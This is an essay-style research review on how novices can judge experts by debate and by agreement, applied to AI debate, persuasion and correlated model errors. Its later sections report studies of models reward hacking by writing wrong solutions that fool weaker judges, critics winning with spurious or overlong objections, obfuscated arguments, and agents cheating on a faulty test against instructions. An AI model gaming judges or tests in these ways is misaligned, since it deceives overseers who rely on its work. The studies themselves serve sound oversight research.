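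Some AI systems may already qualify as experts by the reputational standard. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that many people now treat generative AI as an authority for tasks such as programming and summarising medical consultations. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) questions whether this makes a system an expert, because human experts earn their status by cultivating skills and negotiating with an audience, and AI systems do neither. This counts against AI systems if experts must earn their recognition, but if recognition alone is enough, it doesn't matter how a system gained it or whether its answers are any good.

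An AI system that gives laypeople correct answers they could not find themselves also fits Goldman's 2016 definition, and one that produces new proofs does part of what Croce asks of experts. But Croce also requires understanding and intellectual virtues. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems have neither, and that the expert is the combination of a system and a person who has learned to use it well. By this standard, a system would not be an expert even if it were nearly always right.

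In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues that language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Accountability gives human experts a reason to be careful, so a novice has reason to look harder for other evidence of reliability when it is missing. But a lack of accountability does not show that a model's answers are wrong, and the novice may have other evidence that they are reliable.

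Goldman's weak sense of "expert" may be the easiest for a language model to satisfy. A model trained on a field's literature can often summarise the evidence and report what leading researchers think of it, and a novice can check many of these reports against the literature. But a model can report researchers' views correctly and still be wrong about the primary questions, whose answers the novice can't simply look up.

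## Does winning the argument show who knows more?

Novices who cannot look up the answer to a question may still hear two experts argue about it. Jurors hear rival experts under cross-examination, and voters watch economists quarrel on television. Arguments are the first of Goldman's five sources of evidence, and the one Plato attacked in the *Gorgias*. Goldman thinks they can still help a novice, though mostly not by persuading the novice that the premises are true.

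### Judging the argument or judging the arguer

Goldman calls it direct argumentative justification when a listener comes to believe an argument's conclusion because they have good reason to believe its premises and to think those premises strongly support it. One crash specialist could learn from another this way, but a novice rarely can, because many of the premises are esoteric and the novice seldom knows what other evidence might count against the conclusion.

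Indirect argumentative justification starts from how well each expert argues. Suppose two economists, Adams and Baker, debate a tax. Whenever Baker offers evidence, Adams produces what looks like a rebuttal. When Adams offers evidence, Baker never manages to rebut it. A novice cannot tell whether Adams's rebuttals are any good, but Goldman thinks the pattern still gives the novice some reason to believe Adams. The reasoning takes two steps:

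1. Adams argued better, and the best explanation is that Adams knows more about the question or is better at reasoning about it.
2. People with more expertise on a question are more likely to be right about it, so Adams's conclusion is probably the correct one.

This is one way for a novice to have reasons to trust an expert (R*) without having the expert's own reasons (R).

Goldman calls Adams's advantage "dialectical superiority," by which he does not mean greater debating skill. He says quick, smooth replies may also suggest that an expert has thought about the objections before, but he considers this a much weaker sign because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can reply that way without knowing more.

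Both steps can fail. The first is weak if there are other plausible explanations for Adams's win. Adams may have debated more often, had longer to prepare, or drawn the side that is easier to defend in ten minutes. Baker may be a careful researcher who will not answer a question without checking the figures. The second step fails when the better-informed expert is wrong, which is quite possible on a difficult question.

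Many novices never see the experts' full arguments. Experts often set these out only in journals or at conferences, and the public reads a short account in the press. Someone who knows only that Adams supports the tax and Baker opposes it cannot judge which of them argued better.

### How much a win is worth

Suppose the novice has no idea which economist knows more, and so starts out 50% confident that it is Adams. Suppose also that the more knowledgeable economist wins 75% of debates like this one. Adams's win is then three times as probable if Adams knows more (75%) as it is if Baker does (25%). This ratio, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, is called the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 3 should raise the novice's confidence that Adams knows more from 50% to 75%.

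The second step, from knowing more to being right, weakens the result. Suppose that exactly one of the two is right about the tax, and that the more knowledgeable economist is right in 80% of such disagreements. The probability that Adams is right is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, so a convincing win raises the novice's confidence in Adams from 50% to only 65%.

Now suppose the less knowledgeable economist has hired a good coach, and the two win equally often. Adams may perform as brilliantly as before, but that performance is now equally probable whether Adams is the more or the less knowledgeable of the two. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the novice should stay at 50%. If the less knowledgeable side wins more often, as Gorgias boasted that orators would, the novice should favour whoever lost.

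| How often the more knowledgeable expert wins | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the winner knows more | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 90% | 74% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% | 65% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 40% | 44% |

No real novice knows these percentages, but the example helps answer an objection from Grundmann, who points out that a quack might argue as well as a genuine expert, or better. A win is still some evidence of expertise if quacks win less often than experts do. To show that novices should ignore debates altogether, a critic has to show that quacks win about as often as experts do.

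The calculation also assumes that being right does not in itself make a case easier to argue. If it does, a win is stronger evidence than the table shows. Supporters of AI debate rely on that possibility.

### Coached experts

Scott Brewer's *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) gives a reason to think that people who know less may win about as often in court as those who know more. Brewer discusses experts' performance under the heading of demeanour. Goldman reports that he thinks demeanour is an especially bad guide where people will pay a lot for it, as they did in the time of the sophists and still do in adversarial legal systems. A lawyer can choose a witness for persuasiveness and then rehearse the testimony. A party with a weak case has at least as much reason to do this as one with a strong case, so the market may favour the wrong side.

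In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero considers situations where the expert's interests may differ from the listener's, which he thinks include most dealings with doctors, lawyers, mechanics and politicians. In these situations, a coach can teach an expert to respond confidently to every objection, even those the expert can't answer. Since the novices are not following the content, Guerrero sees "virtually no limit to the effectiveness of the coaching", and he suggests that this may be why film stars so often become politicians.

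This seems to overstate what a coach can do. The opponent understands the content and can point out that a confident reply has missed the question. Coaching also can't remove a contradiction between an expert's testimony and a report the same expert published last year. But Guerrero is right about polish. If only one side hires a coach, polish misleads the novice, and if both sides do, it may hide any difference in knowledge. He grants that novices might do better if nobody had a reason to exploit their reactions, so the cue is more useful at a scientific meeting than at a trial.

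A novice might try to judge how good the replies are instead of how fluent they sound. Grundmann argues that this leads to a dilemma. If the novice looks for quick answers and frequent objections, the test is easy to apply, but a quack can pass it. Looking for correct answers and good objections is a reliable test, but applying it takes the expertise that the novice lacks.

Some features of a debate escape this dilemma, at least in part. The philosopher David Matheson, writing about the problem in 2005, also looked at how experts react to challenges. A novice can ignore the manner of the reaction and check whether the expert answered the question or changed the subject, whether the expert described the opponent's view accurately, and whether the expert kept repeating a publicly refuted claim without ever responding to the refutation. Guerrero himself lists misrepresenting opponents and ignoring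 refutations among the signs that an expert lacks integrity. To check for misrepresentation, a novice may need only the opponent's own words.

Such faults count against an expert more than their absence counts in the expert's favour. The same was true of the contradictions Socrates looked for. A novice who catches Baker misquoting Adams has evidence against Baker, but if neither economist misquotes anyone, the novice can again only compare their performances. Even an unanswered objection may be weak evidence, since a novice may not be able to tell whether it was too silly to deserve an answer.

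### The case for AI debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using arguments to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides which is right. Training rewards the winner. Irving and his co-authors hypothesised that it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one. A liar has to defend the whole story, while an equally able opponent only has to find one flaw and show it to the judge. If they are right, a system trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth.

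This differs from Goldman's inference. If the debaters are two copies of one model, they have the same knowledge and training, so a win cannot show that one of them knows more. Instead, the judge infers directly from a debater's performance that its answer is true, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend. Using equal debaters removes several rival explanations for Adams's win, such as better coaching or more practice, but the inference then depends on whether judges can recognise a flaw when a debater points it out.

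Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where a rater sees a model's case for its own answer and nobody argues the other side.

### Why hidden texts mattered

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments, which gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates about reading-comprehension questions did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and judges then did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges when the text was hidden from them. Making the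 debaters more persuasive further improved the judges' accuracy, as Irving's hypothesis would predict. But when *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate with judges answering the questions themselves, debate did not consistently do better unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, explain why debate helps more when the text is hidden from the judge. A judge who has not read a story lacks the evidence that would settle the question, and two debaters arguing opposite sides will bring out much of it. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the story too, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from judging it better.

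The hidden-text experiments probably make debate look more useful to novices than it is. A juror who has not seen a document can judge the right passage as well as anyone once somebody reads it out. Goldman's novice is often much worse off, like a juror who has read the document but cannot understand it.

Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. Experimenters often have the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. In those cases no opponent objects, so the judge hears only a skilled argument for the wrong answer.

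### Human judges on unfamiliar questions

Carro and colleagues came closer to the real problem by hiding no text and choosing topics that most of the public knows little about. They picked ten topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair in three turns of at most 100 words.

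The judges had no expertise in the topics. Each chose a statement, rated their confidence, read one debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and the rest with a mistaken one, to see whether debate corrected or misled them. Across five experiments, 507 people took part.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no significant difference, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The judges were also right more often when they were highly confident after the debate, so their confidence was some guide to whether they were right.

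The improvement is real, but the judges were still often wrong. They chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. After hearing a leading AI system argue for the truth, they were right less than 58% of the time. The debate group also had more room to improve, because it started about ten points below the consultancy group. When Carro and colleagues asked judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the rise was not statistically significant. Groups of judges did better than individuals. With weighted voting, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

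Weaker AI judges benefited from debate much less consistently. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they were hardly novices, and a judge who is usually right has more correct answers that a good argument for the wrong side could overturn.

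Rahman and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared judges who held mainstream beliefs with judges who were sceptical of them, using both people and AI models. Carro and colleagues adopted a similar division but gave each person only one debate, so that what people learned in one debate could not affect their judgment of the next. (A later section covers the effect of prior beliefs on whom people trust.)

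### Winning by rhetoric

If the truth is easier to defend, an honest debater should be able to beat a manipulative one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how far manipulation could shift a judge when both debaters had the same evidence. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts.

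The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tactics: anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first; logical fallacies; unnecessary jargon; and extra length. They sometimes used the tactic to help the system accusing the culprit and sometimes to help the other, so that they could separate the effect of the tactic from the effect of being right.

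Each of 369 people judged one of the 68 debates and received a small bonus for naming the culprit. The tactics moved judgments an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side's support was about 17 points higher when it used a tactic than when its opponent did, and the 8.6 figure is half that difference. Each of the four tactics had an estimated effect of between 7 and 11 points, but the experiment was too small to show that any one of them worked by itself.

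Liu and colleagues also selected tactics that were likely to work. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and moved none away, so the result does not show how much ordinary rhetoric matters. But this selection makes the experiment more relevant to AI debate, because training a system to win debates also selects whatever moves the judge.

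Manipulation that helps both sides equally does not favour falsehood, but it makes a win weaker evidence of who is right. If judges respond partly to jargon, a win partly reflects who used it. Jargon would favour falsehood if the debater with the worse case used more of it, which seems likely, since that debater has fewer good arguments. Liu and colleagues gave a tactic to only one side at a time, so they could not test whether the effects cancel out when both debaters are manipulative.

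AI systems can already persuade people better than elite debaters can in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters chose the policy issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Their conversations with members of the public moved agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

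Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but they did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. This is some evidence against the idea that coaching can improve persuasiveness without limit, although champion debaters have less to gain from a coach than a nervous witness.

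Holding the AI to roughly human speed and length did close the gap with the coached debaters. The debaters had typically taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. Its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster.

This makes quick, full replies a less reliable sign of knowledge. A person who can instantly produce five relevant facts has probably studied the subject, but an AI system can do this on nearly any subject and for any side. The experiment does not show that the AI misled anyone, because the policy questions had no agreed right answers. The AI also had no opponent in the conversation, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate. Still, the experiment suggests that one-sided persuasion by an AI system is very weak evidence that the system is right.

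### Training systems to convince a judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that Wen and colleagues (2025) showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers. Reward hacking means exploiting a judge's mistakes to earn reward without doing the task well. RLAIF is a version of RLHF in which an AI system gives the feedback.

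Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw this happen when they trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, and they tested debate as a remedy. The researchers had the correct answers, which the judge never saw, so they could measure how often it was fooled. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that looked right. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

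In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times on each problem. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. The judge now stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. This gain is small, but it matters more that accuracy did not collapse as training continued, because developers who lack the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

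Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's speeches. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A critic who wins whether the solution is right or wrong gives the judge no information, which is the case in the table where the likelihood ratio is 1. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that solvers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

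Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared this form of debate with consultancy in five pairs of models. Debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower.

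In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The models that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

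When Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the answer and the critic's opening statement, the judges did just as well. This result fits poorly with Goldman's account, in which the novice learns from seeing who can answer whom. Almost all of these judges' gain came from a single objection they could check, such as an input on which a program would give the wrong output. This kind of objection gives a judge who could not assess the whole program a small piece of direct argumentative justification, and the judge does not need to infer anything about the critic's expertise.

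The same distinction probably applies to human experts. A juror learns a good deal when Adams shows that Baker's figures do not add up, because the juror can check the addition. The juror learns much less when Adams merely has an answer to everything, and may learn nothing if Adams has practised on similar jurors. Novices therefore have reason to prefer debates in which experts must raise objections that novices can check, and to be wary of any expert, human or AI, who has had many chances to learn what convinces people like them.

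### Arguments too long to check

Even a capable and honest opponent cannot always produce a checkable objection. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into, say, 200 steps that each look plausible. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false, and so that at least one step is wrong, but be unable to find it. A historian who receives a 900-page conspiracy theory is in much the same position. AI researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

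It is a serious problem for Irving's hypothesis, because refuting a lie is no longer easier than telling one. It also produces the pattern that Goldman took as a sign of expertise, in which one side offers evidence and the other cannot rebut it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a reply called prover–estimator debate. Elasky and colleagues describe it as an attempt to reduce the risk that arguments will persuade judges who cannot evaluate them. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, states how probable each step is but does not have to find the false one. If the prover thinks an estimate is wrong, it must choose that step and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The two then argue about that step in the same way, until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check.

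In the example, the estimator could give each of the 200 steps a probability of 99.5%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a probability of 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore say that the conclusion is probably false without knowing where the mistake is. The prover cannot easily object, because no single estimate is obviously wrong.

But small changes to the estimates make a large difference. If each step had a probability of 99.9% instead, the whole argument would have a probability of about 82%. Hardly anyone can tell a 99.5% certainty from a 99.9% one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have to assume that the answer is stable, meaning that it does not depend on such tiny differences. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The assumption fails when a conclusion depends on hundreds of steps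 that must all be right.

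## How much does agreement among experts prove?

The second of Goldman's five sources of evidence is the number of experts who accept a conclusion. A novice can use it even when the argument is too long to follow, and it seems to require no knowledge of the field. If nine economists support a tax and one opposes it, the novice can side with the nine. But Goldman thinks counting experts can mislead, because the value of an extra expert's agreement depends on how that expert came to agree.

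### What a second opinion adds

Suppose an expert who answers 80% of the yes-or-no questions in a field correctly endorses a claim that a novice thinks is as likely to be true as false. Since this expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the novice's confidence should rise from 50% to 80%.

Then a second expert endorses the claim too. Goldman calculates the likelihood ratio for the two endorsements together, which is the product of two ratios:

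1. The probability that the first expert endorses the claim if it is true, divided by the probability of this if it is false.
2. The probability that the second expert agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability of this if it is false.

The first ratio is still 4. The second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second ratio is greater than 1, meaning this expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

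Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once the guru endorses a claim, each follower is certain to endorse it whether it is true or false. The second ratio is therefore 1, and even a thousand followers leave the novice 80% confident. The followers are as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. A follower who repeats the guru's opinions only 40% of the time, regardless of whether they are true, also adds nothing.

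Two experts are conditionally independent if their opinions are linked only through the truth. They will often agree, because both are usually right, but a mistake by one doesn't make the other more likely to make the same mistake. In that case the second ratio is also 4, so the two endorsements together have a likelihood ratio of 16.

| Who endorses the claim | Likelihood ratio | Novice's confidence |
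|---|---|---|
| One expert | 4 | 80% |
| An expert and a blind follower | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
| An expert and a colleague who would catch half of the expert's mistakes | 4 × 2 = 8 | 89% |
| Two independent experts | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |

When experts disagree, the opinions of the smaller group can be stronger evidence. Suppose a guru and 20 blind followers reject a claim that two independent experts accept. If each independent opinion shifts the odds by a factor of 4 and the followers' opinions add nothing, the evidence favours the claim by 16 to 4. A novice who started at even odds should then be 80% confident that the two are right. Goldman says he would not favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous, because he assumes they depend more on their leaders' opinions. He accepts that counting may be justified when almost all the experts are on one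 side and the novice has reason to think them partly independent. But he thinks closer splits are far more common, and that novices often know too little about the two groups to judge by their size.

### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that what he calls Goldman's non-independence principle is not true in general. The principle holds that an opinion adds nothing if it merely follows one that the novice has already counted. Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. He also defends, with qualifications, siding with the majority of experts. According to Danny Reviews' *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, the strength of experts' evaluations of one another can balance their lack of independence.

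A follower who simply believes a guru can plausibly still add evidence for the guru's claims, because followers have often chosen their guru. Suppose a novice thinks the guru is equally likely to be an expert who is right 80% of the time or a fraud who is right 50% of the time. The guru's word raises the novice's confidence in a claim from 50% to 65%. Now the novice meets a follower who would accept 90% of experts as a guru but only 30% of frauds. The follower has never thought about the claim, but her loyalty makes it 75% likely that the guru is an expert, which raises the novice's confidence in the claim to 72.5%.

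Goldman's formula can accommodate this follower. She is more likely to agree with the guru about a true claim than about a false one, so she is not a blind follower in Goldman's sense. A novice should therefore not assume that followers' opinions are worthless just because they all come from the guru. But followers like her can only provide evidence that the guru is an expert. However many there are, they cannot raise the novice's confidence above 80%, because that is how confident the guru's word would make the novice if he were certainly an expert.

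Coady thinks that economists' work on information cascades shows what is right in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people give their opinions in turn and can see the earlier ones. Suppose two experts endorse a claim, each on separate evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. A third expert has equally good evidence against the claim, but two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so the third reasonably endorses it too. So does everyone after that. A hundred experts may then agree based on only two experts' evidence, although nobody has been foolish or servile.

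The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that even a completely dependent opinion can count as evidence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her view using a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give the opposite one, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. For Lackey, if Chad checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable, his dependence was autonomous, and his agreement is some reason to prefer Beth's answer to Anna's. If he copied blindly, his opinion is worthless as evidence. But Lackey thinks this is because Chad was irrational and so was not Beth's equal, so we don't need a special rule about dependence to explain it.

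Barnett replies that an additional opinion can be worthless even if its holder is rational and has copied nobody. Imagine that Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people do it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, you should think the two equally likely. The millions may never have met, but once you have heard from one of them, you know what the rest will say. Barnett therefore thinks that the value of agreement depends on how far you could have predicted it in advance, and that copying is only the most obvious thing that makes it predictable.

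Barnett argues that agreement between some experts is stronger evidence than agreement between independent experts. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six. If they are independent, an answer they share is about 96% likely to be right. If they are good at different topics and never make the same mistake, an answer they share is certain to be right.

### Why some dissent can help

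Experts who want to be right have good reason to listen to their colleagues, but if they simply adopt their colleagues' opinions, their agreement is weaker evidence for everyone else. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén addresses this conflict by separating what experts believe from what they say as experts. A doctor giving a second opinion may be privately influenced by the first doctor's diagnosis, but can still report the diagnosis that the symptoms and test results alone support. Dellsén proves that, other things being equal, agreement among more autonomous experts is a better guide to the truth.

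In the example above, two independent experts would both endorse 64% of true claims and 4% of false ones, whereas an expert and a blind follower would both endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Copying therefore makes agreement somewhat more common on true claims but five times as common on false ones. Dellsén grants that autonomous experts may agree less often and take longer to do so.

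Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a large majority with a few dissenters is often better evidence than complete agreement. Experts who adopt the majority view will probably end up unanimous, so dissent is evidence that they have not done so. Psychologists have also found that pressure to conform is strongest when the majority is unanimous and falls sharply when anyone dissents. Scientists feel this pressure too. In the early twentieth century the physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered a new form of radiation, "N-rays", and several other French physicists then reported seeing them, presumably because of his standing.

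However, each dissenter is also some evidence against the theory, so dissent supports the theory only if it reduces the suspicion of groupthink by enough to outweigh that evidence. Dellsén limits the argument to questions on which experts could still be wrong, so a few dissenters about whether the Earth is round should not make anyone more confident that it is.

Disagreement about other questions in the same field can also be evidence for a consensus. Dellsén points out in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that a group that agrees on an unjustified theory probably reaches agreement too easily, and so would probably agree on much else. If experts argue about nearly everything except one theory, that is a reason to think their evidence for it is good. This assumes that groups that agree for bad reasons disagree less about other things. A sect whose members quarrel over everything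 except its founder's authority would be an exception.

Dellsén mentions a panel of geneticists that the US National Academy of Sciences convened in the 1950s to report on the effects of atomic radiation. The panel presented a consensus on the main questions but didn't disclose how much its members disagreed on related ones, apparently to protect its authority. If Dellsén is right, disclosing those disagreements might have given the public more reason to trust the consensus.

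### What novices can find out about independence

Goldman describes two ways an expert can agree with another without merely copying. The expert can use separate evidence, such as an independent experiment, or can examine the first expert's reasons, look for objections and find that the objections fail. A novice who cannot assess an experiment may still be able to find out whether two laboratories collected their own data or analysed the same set. It is harder to know whether an expert who read a colleague's argument would have rejected a bad one, but the expert's history may help, because agreement is stronger evidence from someone who has often criticised that colleague than from someone who has always taken the colleague's side.

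Agreement is stronger evidence when the experts' motives made it hard to predict. If a rival group confirms a result it would have gained prestige by refuting, the novice could not easily have predicted the agreement. Agreement among one professor's former students is less surprising. The order in which experts announced their opinions can also help, since those who did so before a famous colleague cannot have been following that colleague.

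A novice can sometimes make experts' opinions more independent. A patient who wants a second opinion can ask the second doctor for a diagnosis before revealing the first doctor's. This prevents the second doctor from deferring to the first, although both may still make the same mistake because they learned it at medical school.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices who know nothing about how experts influence one another may assume by default that the experts are independent. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field very often share a teacher or an influential colleague, and novices can know this. Levy objects that judging whether experts are independent takes expertise (a later section covers this).

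### Asking several AI models

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can easily ask another chatbot. The second answer is useful if the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

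Models from the same company were more alike. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies. This is a problem for novices, who will naturally ask the best models available. It also affects developers who use one model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used this way overrated weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

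In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models came from three different companies, but the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models might have seen some of the outcomes during training, but removing the questions where this seemed likely made almost no difference.

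These figures probably overstate how much the models resemble each other. Spiro measured an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Two forecasters who had never met would have perfectly correlated errors if both always said 50%, because they would make the same error on every question. The figure for human forecasters comes from other research, so the comparison may not be fair.

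### How many independent forecasters is a crowd worth?

The average of many independent estimates is usually more accurate than a single one because the errors partly cancel out. Correlated errors cancel less. If *N* forecasters are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The formula gives *N* when ρ is 0, so every forecaster counts fully, and 1 when ρ is 1, because they all make the same errors. For any value in between, each additional forecaster adds less than the one before, and the result never exceeds 1/ρ.

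| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters are worth | 10 are worth | 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between copies of a small Llama model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The researchers had the copies bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. The market was about as accurate with 5 copies as with 40.

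Using models from different families reduced the correlation to about 0.40, at which ten forecasters would provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. A novice who saw all ten agree could still easily overestimate the evidence.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, the family of training methods that includes RLHF. After this training, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one, whose accuracy also rose from 67.9% to 78.1%. So the same training can make a model a better adviser while making its copies less useful as second opinions. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations. The researchers also tested no model above 70 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the leading systems.

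### Hard questions and shared mistakes

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects. Two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the multiple-choice data that Kim and colleagues had used, and allowed for each question's difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

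But researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, so the calculation won't detect the blind spot. Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models hardly seemed correlated when analysed alone, but seemed more correlated when models from other companies were included. They conclude that they cannot tell which explanation is correct for this set of models.

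Why experts make the same mistakes may not matter much to a novice. Suppose two experts never influence each other and are always right on easy questions but right only 60% of the time on hard ones. If half the questions are easy, each expert is right 80% of the time overall. A novice who can't tell which questions are hard should be 89% confident in an answer both experts give, compared with 94% for the independent experts in the earlier table. A novice who knows the question is hard should be only 69% confident. Difficulty may explain why two AI models make the same mistakes, but it does not make their agreement more reliable. The reason does matter when comparing AI models with human experts, who may find the same questions hard.

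### When AI agents see one another's work

The models that Kim and colleagues studied answered separately, but AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work, which gives their mistakes another way to spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty. Agents could respond honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

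In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents who saw a record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing in the record was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

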